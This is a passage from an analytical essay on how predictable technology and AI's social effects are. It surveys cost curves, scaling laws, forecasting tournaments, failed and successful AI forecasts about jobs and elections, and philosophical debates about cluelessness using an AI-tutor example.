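To predict when prices will reach these levels, a forecaster has to know how fast production will grow. A simpler rule, which researchers call Moore's law after Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips, avoids this by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. When production grows at a steady rate, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that they performed almost equally well on real data. Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly better across 51 products, even though they gave it the actual figures for later production, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

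They also warn that nobody has established that production makes costs fall. Cheaper panels sell better, so falling costs may be partly responsible for the growth in production. A forecaster who expects existing trends to continue can largely ignore this, but a government that subsidises panels to make them cheaper needs to know whether producing more of them will lower their cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far such forecasts go wrong. They took 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and pretended to be at various points in the past. Using only the previous six years of data each time, they applied the simpler rule to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what really happened. In the basic version of their theory,

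expected squared error ≈ K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost. K is the typical size of the random jumps from year to year, h is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, h, is there because random jumps accumulate, and the second because a small mistake in the estimated trend matters more the further the trend is extended. With five yearly changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) is five times as large.

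The actual squared errors were about twice that large, because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their formula matched the errors well over the whole 20 years. They could therefore estimate in advance how wrong their forecasts were likely to be, which is rare in social forecasting.

Their forecast for solar panels started from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and a fall of about 10 per cent a year. The middle estimate for 2030 was about 15 cents, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent, so they were confident that the price would fall but not about how far. For 2023, the same trend gives about 34 cents in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the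 actual cost at about 26 cents.

These results probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. A smooth overall cost trend can also hide components whose costs behave differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become steadily cheaper, but that installation and the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades, so they expect the cost of wind power to level off while solar power keeps getting cheaper.

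### What a scaling law can forecast

Machine learning has its own version of these curves. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. A *scaling law* relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it has learned from:

L = e + a ÷ p^i + b ÷ d^k

Here p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), d is the amount of text, and e is the part of the loss that no amount of either can remove. Researchers estimate e, a, b, i and k from smaller models. If i is 0.34, a value Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, multiplying the number of parameters by ten makes the second term 54 per cent smaller. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with thousands of times less computing.

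Users, however, care about what the model can do, and the loss is a much poorer guide to that. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Small changes to a test could also change the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, results were erratic in one study but followed a clean curve in another that set up the test differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better techniques may solve some of these problems.

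By late 2026 researchers had made some progress in estimating scaling laws from small models. Many had found the laws unreliable at that scale, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced this mainly to poor tuning of the training settings. They could not reliably estimate a law when they tried 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, starting from models of just 4 million parameters. They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same skills. But this doesn't show beforehand what those skills will be, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting performance on tasks as a challenge.

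Some evidence suggests that even sudden jumps in ability have early signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined small models that all suddenly learned to continue a repeated sequence after about 2.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text). A simpler internal mechanism, which keeps track of the previous token, had appeared earlier in training. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew where to look because others had already worked out how models perform this skill. Nobody has a similar account of most skills that matter to society.

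In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use this kind of loss as a shared measure of progress when setting safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as one good candidate among several. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

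oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. As companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, forecasts based on pretraining loss will probably miss more of what their models can do.

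### Simulating the economy

Doyne Farmer, who worked on all four cost studies above, thinks complexity science can improve economic forecasts too. In his book *Making Sense of Chaos* (2024), he argues for *agent-based models*, which simulate many households or firms, each following its own rules, and add up the results. Schelling's checkerboard is a very simple one. Many standard economic models assume that markets settle into balance, whereas an agent-based model can show what happens while they are out of balance.

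In spring 2020, Farmer, Anton Pichler and colleagues used a model to forecast how the effects of Britain's pandemic lockdown would spread from one industry to another. They estimated which people could not do their jobs and what customers would stop buying, then traced the resulting shortages. For example, a steel plant has to stop when it runs out of iron, but it can keep operating for a while without management consultants.

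On 21 May, Pichler and colleagues forecast that second-quarter output would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. It was 22.1 per cent lower. They report that the Bank of England had expected a fall of about 30 per cent, and that the median forecast from other institutions and firms was a fall of 16.6 per cent.

That is an impressive result, but it was one number for one quarter, and more than half of that quarter had already passed. The model also simulated whole industries, so it was only loosely agent-based. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a broader test in 2023, using a model of Austria with millions of agents. Its forecasts could compete with those of standard economic models. This suggests that simulating individual agents doesn't reduce accuracy, though it may not improve it much either. The advantage is that such a model can also estimate which industries and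 households will gain or lose.

The lockdown model worked because Farmer's group knew a lot about which jobs people could do from home and what each industry buys from the others. To build a similar model of machine learning's effects, researchers would need to know which tasks AI will take over and how firms will reorganise around it. Nobody has some of that knowledge yet, which is Popper's point again. People may also change the rules they follow, as Lucas warned in his critique. Such a model would be more useful for working out what follows from an assumption, such as "AI does half of all bookkeeping by 2030", than for judging whether the assumption is right.

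### From most to least foreseeable

For someone trying to forecast machine learning over the next few years, the evidence supports roughly this order.

1. *Inputs*, such as chips, data centres and electricity. Companies order these and start building long before they use them, so an observer can see much of what is coming. Over a decade the order of the first two items may reverse, because Farmer and Lafond found that production seems more likely than cost to stray from its trend.

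2. *Costs*. Many manufactured goods have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and researchers have measured how quickly forecasts of this go wrong. It is less certain that the cost of using an AI model will behave like the cost of a solar panel, since the service itself keeps changing.

3. *Capabilities*. Researchers can forecast a model's average error well and its general level of ability moderately well, but often not whether it will have a particular skill. Reinforcement learning makes this harder.

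4. *Adoption*. This depends on price and ability, and also on habits, laws and what other people choose. Solar power shows how forecasts can miss in both directions even when costs behave as expected. Farmer and Lafond noted that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027, and it won't come close. Yet Baumgärtner and Farmer found that several scenarios in a database used for climate reports put solar capacity in 2040 below what is already running today.

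5. *Social effects*. These depend on everything above, on uses that people have yet to invent, and on how others respond to those uses. Forecasts can change them too, and imitation makes them partly a matter of luck.

This order applies to point predictions, but a pattern prediction about a social effect can be safer than a point prediction about a cost. A city that widens a busy motorway can be more confident of attracting extra drivers than a solar company can be of the price of a panel in ten years. Likewise, a public office can expect more complaints once AI can write them, without knowing how many.

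## How well people have forecast the social effects of technology and AI

The record of past forecasts is a further test of how predictable technology's social effects are. The best-known forecasts are a poor guide to that record, because people tend to repeat funny mistakes and rarely quote correct forecasts that now sound obvious. For example, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that the world had a market for about five computers. People still repeat this, although nobody has found evidence that he said it.

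Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions and get 800 right. A writer can still fill a chapter with the 50 silliest mistakes, and the chapter would read much the same if only 100 had been right. A fair test sets the questions, deadlines and scoring rule before anyone knows the answers. It also compares the forecasters with a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing will change.

### Two tournaments for social scientists

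*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tests from the first year of the pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams used 39 months of American data to predict monthly figures for the next year, choosing from twelve measures. Three were about well-being (life satisfaction, and positive and negative feeling on social media) and three about politics (support for each main party, and polarisation). The other six were explicit and implicit measures of bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and stereotypes about gender and careers. The explicit measures were based on what people say, and the implicit ones on a psychological test. In November, 120 teams, some of them returning, used newer data to forecast the last six months of the same period.

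To compare such different measures, the Collaborative divided each team's average error by the average error that a simple rule had made on earlier data. The rule was to guess that next month will be the same as this month. If support for a party usually moves by 1 point a month and a team's forecasts are off by 3 points, the team scores 3. A score above 1 means that the team did worse than the rule had done. In the first tournament, the average score was above 1 on nine of the twelve measures. That standard is harsh, because the rule was tested on calmer years.

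The other comparisons were fairer, and the social scientists still did badly. The Collaborative used three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which adds random steps like those in the past) and a straight line through earlier data. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three on only one measure, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second they did so on five, but their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as the straight line's.

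The Collaborative also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the American public. Overall, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than the public's. The scientists did better on only four of the twelve measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation.

Teams did better if they had a member who had published research on the topic, had entered forecasting tournaments before, or used past data with a simple model. Teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, which supplied about 40 per cent of the forecasts, did no better than the public. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. These differences between teams were small, and accuracy depended much more on which measure a team was forecasting. Measures that had fluctuated a lot in the past tended to be harder to forecast.

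Surprisingly, errors in the first tournament were larger for the first six months than for the last six. Many teams had assumed that the measures would stay near their latest values. The pandemic pushed several of them away from those values, and they later drifted back. Teams that entered both tournaments made better forecasts for the same months once they had data from the start of the pandemic. But returning teams that revised their forecasts did no better than newcomers, so fresh data seems to have helped more than practice.

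The Collaborative suggests several explanations. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories, and their findings may not carry over to a whole country. Their training also focuses more on explaining past events than on predicting future ones. The pandemic may also have made the year unusually hard to forecast.

A straight-line forecast does well only when things are changing steadily, so the fact that experts did worse than one doesn't mean society is unpredictable. The results show that expertise added little beyond extending the trend, at least in one country over one year.

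### Underestimating AI, overestimating green technology

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast further into the future. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

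Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

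| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But they were not independent, since the same improvements in language models improve results on all four. The forecasters therefore made one large error, about the speed of AI progress, rather than four separate errors.

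The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million.

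Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

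The tournament also asked about human extinction. In 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but nobody can currently use these scores to settle the disagreement.

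Hardly any of these questions were about society. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the Olympiad medal without knowing how it would affect mathematicians' careers.

### Jobs, radiologists and fake videos

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of being automated, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a model on these judgements, using nine features of the work such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and applied it to 702 occupations.

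Many readers took the result as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne had said they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2025. Their ranking of occupations has also matched events poorly. They put the risk of automation at 79 per cent for lorry drivers and about 4 per cent for both writers and software developers. By 2026, language models could do much of what writers and developers do, while people still drove most lorries.

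In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a similar estimate for the OECD. They used data on what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often do different tasks, and got 9 per cent for the United States. The two careful estimates differed by a factor of five, even though neither had to predict how employers would respond.

More recent evidence on jobs is mixed. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. It also cites a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers do not claim that AI was the cause. An effect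 on new entrants would be easy to miss in national totals.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The ten years ran out in autumn 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks forecasts about AI, cites an August article in Ars Technica that found radiologists' work had changed but computers had not replaced them. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

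Hinton was more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those who used standard screening, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Most of the reduction came from having one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk scans. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Following his 2016 advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists.

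Before the many elections of 2024, people commonly feared *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings made with AI. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk for the next two years, and the Forum's report stressed the role of AI. In one real attempt that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

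The flood of AI misinformation that many people expected in the 2024 elections did not arrive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI from those elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated, though Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure. Fact-checkers also see little of what people send each other privately, so these figures probably miss some cases.

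Later evidence gives some reason for concern. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, but a similar video could matter in a close election. Experiments published in *Nature* that December found that a short conversation with a chatbot could change people's support for a candidate by several points on a 100-point scale. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, which most voters may not do during a campaign. Still, the forecasters of 2024 may have been right that AI can influence elections, but wrong to concentrate on fake videos.

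### Did AI make programmers faster?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made an unusually direct comparison of forecasts with results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

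Becker and colleagues measured how AI affected the time programmers took to finish tasks. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers predicted 76 minutes with it. Experts in economics predicted 61 minutes and experts in machine learning 62, even though they were paid more for better predictions. The task actually took 119 minutes with AI. When the study ended, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

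Because the study had only 16 people, the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later models. These programmers knew their large projects extremely well, which left less room for AI to help. Earlier experiments that found large gains mostly used small artificial tasks, or counted lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

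METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new ones about 4 per cent faster, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The programmers' adaptation to AI had therefore made its effect harder to measure, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

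METR then ran a pilot that compared two AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast on this one task.

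In a larger, company-wide investigation, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

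These studies measure different things, so they can't be read as one trend. But a manager who treated the 2025 trial as a forecast for late 2026 would probably have been badly wrong, even though the trial was more careful than most of the evidence available at the time.

### Fewer call-centre workers, except where there are more

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) compared this forecast with the continued growth of outsourcing in the Philippines. A forecast without a date is hard to score because the forecaster can always say the change is still coming.

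Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all eight in the last two years. The decline began in rich countries around the time that AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call centres have stalled or shrunk since the launch of ChatGPT, while other office work has kept growing, which makes a general slump a less likely explanation.

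Yet call centres and related services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also reports that overseas call centres are still growing, and quotes an economist who thinks AI is helping them expand.

Employment can fall globally while rising in the Philippines, for example if an American firm closes an office in Ohio and opens a smaller one in Manila. The figures also come from different sources and periods. The Philippine figures are for 2025 and include some other office services, whereas Revelio Labs found the steepest fall in its most recent quarter.

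Forecasts that the outsourcing industry would collapse were wrong about the Philippines, but the industry's growth there does not show that AI has had no effect. It might have grown faster without AI. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects a target that was too ambitious. The old target required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, and the industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also be making clients hesitate. Worldwide, AI has probably had some effect on the industry.

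### Capability, adoption and adaptation

Some of these forecasters misjudged *capability*, or what the machine would be able to do. They include the participants in the 2022 tournament, and Frey and Osborne, who considered writers safe. Others misjudged *adoption*, or how quickly organisations would use the technology. Meta, for example, scrapped a plan to reorganise around AI that included cutting some teams by 60 per cent, according to an Ars Technica article that AI Forecast Ledger lists.

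The hardest errors to avoid are probably those about *adaptation*, meaning how people change what they do once the technology arrives. Suppose ten radiologists spend 40 per cent of their time reading scans, and software halves the time each scan takes. The hospital could then manage with eight. But if quicker results lead doctors to order twice as many scans, reading takes as much time as before, and the hospital still needs all ten. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the software was could not tell whether the hospital would need eight radiologists or ten without knowing how doctors would respond.

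Adaptation can also take decades. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories got most of the benefit of electric motors only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Early on, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

In recent years, experts seem to have underestimated what AI would be able to do and expected it to change jobs sooner than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level in mathematics, and Becker and colleagues reported that AI was slowing down experienced programmers. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of well-known cases, and there are exceptions. For example, enrolment in computing fell while AI's effect on programmers' jobs was still in dispute. Anyone who waits for job losses before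 looking for social effects may therefore look too late.

### Whether AI can forecast better

AI systems are now competitive with very good human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus has regularly matched a team of ten professionals against a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

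De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Bots had taken the top two places when it ended in September, the news agency AFP reported. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that bots are people's equals. He thinks the bots' main advantage is speed. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

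Models that forecast quickly could make forecasts of social effects much more useful. A company about to release a chatbot could get probabilities on hundreds of narrow questions, such as whether complaints to a housing office will rise by a fifth within six months, and see how each would change if it released the product to fewer people. De Neufville points out that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely. Asking human forecasters about every alternative, he adds, is often too slow and expensive. But even a better forecaster can't predict the part of an outcome that depends on chance. If many organisations act on forecasts from the same few models, the forecasts may also change what happens.

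Forecasters' success on questions that resolve within months is weaker evidence that they can predict effects over decades. In a forty-year career, a forecaster can learn from her mistakes 160 times if her questions take three months to resolve, but only twice if they take twenty years. AI systems also lack a long record of real forecasts, and testing them on past events is difficult because their training data usually includes the outcomes.

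A few studies have followed human forecasts over decades. One, published by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues in 2023, scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where expertise had not helped in the short run. This suggests that short-term success is some guide to long-term success when the topic is the same and changes slowly. It is a weaker guide for a new technology, which may change the topic itself.

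In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel that checked the list for Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications, about 80 per cent had, probably because computer chips kept getting cheaper at a steady rate. Kahn and Wiener also suggested that people might carry two-way pocket phones. But someone who knew in 1967 that such phones would exist could not have predicted from that alone how they would affect friendships or newspapers.

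## Whether unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out

People have a poor record of predicting how new technologies will affect society, and some take this as a reason to worry less about machine learning. They argue that if nobody can predict its social effects, nobody knows that it will do harm, so decision makers should set possible harms aside and act on the benefits they can see.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this view. He observes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would change. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

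The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everyone, and put the risk at 1 per cent. She could then halve that estimate by thinking up another hundred harmless plans, without learning anything about the aliens.

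Cowen appeals to agnosticism, but he also expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, as he thinks printing's did, even though the press also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He may be right, but his forecast draws on past inventions and depends on which past events AI resembles. Alexander points out that someone could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species evolved and replaced its ancestors.

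Ignorance of long-term effects weakens promises as well as warnings. A company that dismisses warnings of lasting damage to education because nobody can predict the next thirty years can't consistently claim that its product will transform education for the better in that time.

### How even the balance has to be

Suppose a school system is deciding whether to give every pupil an AI tutor, a chatbot that explains lessons and marks practice work. In a trial, pupils learned slightly more maths with it. The officials' estimate of its total value has three parts:

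expected value = known benefits − known harms + expected value of unknown effects

Officials who ignore unknown effects are assuming that they average out to zero. This would be correct if good and bad effects of the same size were equally likely. But when the unknown effects are much larger than the known ones, a slight difference in the odds can reverse the decision. Suppose the known benefits exceed the known harms by 1, and the unknown effects will be worth either +100 or −100. The expected total is 1 at even odds, but falls to −1 if the chance of the bad outcome is 51 per cent.

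### Why pure accidents drop out

James Lenman argued in 2000 that this kind of ignorance defeats consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. He argued that because people have no idea what the long-run consequences of their acts will be, consequentialism can't tell them what to do. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story from Max Tremmel, a German priest, who said that his predecessor at Passau cathedral had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

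Trivial acts can have consequences just as large. If the AI tutor keeps one class five minutes late, parents drive home at a different time and hold up other drivers, and some couple that evening conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is partly a consequence of the late lesson.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that the actual effects of all these accidents probably don't cancel out, although Cowen relied on them doing so, at least for large actions, in a 2006 reply to Lenman. Suppose a choice has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. On average the total ends up about 80 away from zero, and with a million effects it ends up about 800 away. The accidents that follow from the late lesson will therefore probably matter far more than five minutes of maths.

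However, officials have to choose based on what they can expect, not on what will actually happen. For every story in which the late lesson leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which letting the class out on time does. Officials should give both stories the same probability, so together the stories don't change the difference in expected value between the two choices. Greaves calls such cases *simple*.

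Her reasoning uses a form of the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle gives inconsistent answers if people apply it to everything. Officials who divide the future into "the tutor does lasting harm" and "it doesn't" would put the chance of harm at a half, but they would put it at a third if they divided the future into lasting harm, lasting benefit and no lasting change. Alexander's starship example shows the same problem, which also affects his own suggestion that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent.

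Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle for this reason. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted version fails, and that doctors rely on something like it when they draw conclusions from medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning is impossible without it. Greaves's answer seems good enough for pure accidents, because the stories come in matching pairs, so officials don't have to decide how many possibilities there are.

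### Why the AI tutor is a harder case

Greaves contrasts these accidents with *complex* cases, where there are specific reasons to think that one choice will have better long-run effects than another, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the lives saved, but saving children also affects population size. More children survive, though parents may then choose to have fewer. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. The arguments on each side are different in kind, so nobody can pair them off the way one can with the stories about the dictator.

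Greaves mentions raising taxes to pay for education as another complex case, and the AI tutor looks like one too. It might do lasting good by giving patient help to pupils whose parents can't afford a private tutor, and by freeing teachers to work with those who struggle most. It might also do lasting harm if pupils get less practice at working through a problem alone, or if fewer people train as teachers because they expect machines to replace them. There is no equally plausible story in which *rejecting* the tutor discourages people from becoming teachers.

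Some uses of machine learning are much closer to simple cases. Software that plans school bus routes will also change who meets whom, but for nearly all of its possible distant effects, the opposite effect is just as likely. Officials can reasonably judge the software on fuel, punctuality and safety. They still have to count unlikely harms, such as a small chance that it leaks children's addresses, because Greaves treats an effect as foreseeable whenever there is overall reason to think that one choice makes it more likely.

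*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. In the other direction, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be hard without being impossible to answer. Not yet having worked out whether the tutor will do good is very different from claiming that nobody could form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. *Clues for consequentialists* also argues that Lenman is too pessimistic, because there is good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better than others.

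Greaves notes that choosing a job or a degree course meets her conditions, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps they are right not to worry, or perhaps her conditions don't fully explain why some decisions feel troubling.

Commenters on Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, debated whether to count unknown effects as zero. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who argues that people are clueless about which actions best serve the impartial good, said that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't mean they balance exactly, and that learning of just one more effect would upset the balance. Another commenter, Arepo, answered that people should update when they learn of a new effect and keep counting the rest as zero. Arepo's policy is sensible for effects that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't help with the AI tutor's possible harms to independent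 thinking or teacher recruitment, which people have already thought of and have reasons to take seriously.

### Using a range of probabilities

Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this mixed, a rational person should have *imprecise probabilities*. She would keep every probability the evidence allows instead of settling on one number.

Suppose officials simplify the AI tutor's total effect to two outcomes, +10 if it turns out well and −10 if it turns out badly, and count not deploying it as 0. After hearing both sides, they can say only that the chance of a bad outcome, *p*, is between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected value of deployment is

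10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 10 − 20*p*

This is +6 if *p* is 0.2 and −2 if *p* is 0.6. Deploying is better than not deploying when *p* is below 0.5 and worse when *p* is above 0.5.

An official who had to name one number might choose 0.4, which gives an expected value of +2, and go ahead. Greaves allows that settling on a single number may be the right approach. DiGiovanni objects that this is arbitrary, since the official has no reason to choose 0.4 over 0.37 or 0.52. If she keeps the whole range, she needs one of several other rules for deciding.

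| Rule | What officials compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The lowest expected values: −2 and 0 | Reject the tutor |
| Midpoint | The middle of each range: +2 and 0 | Deploy it |
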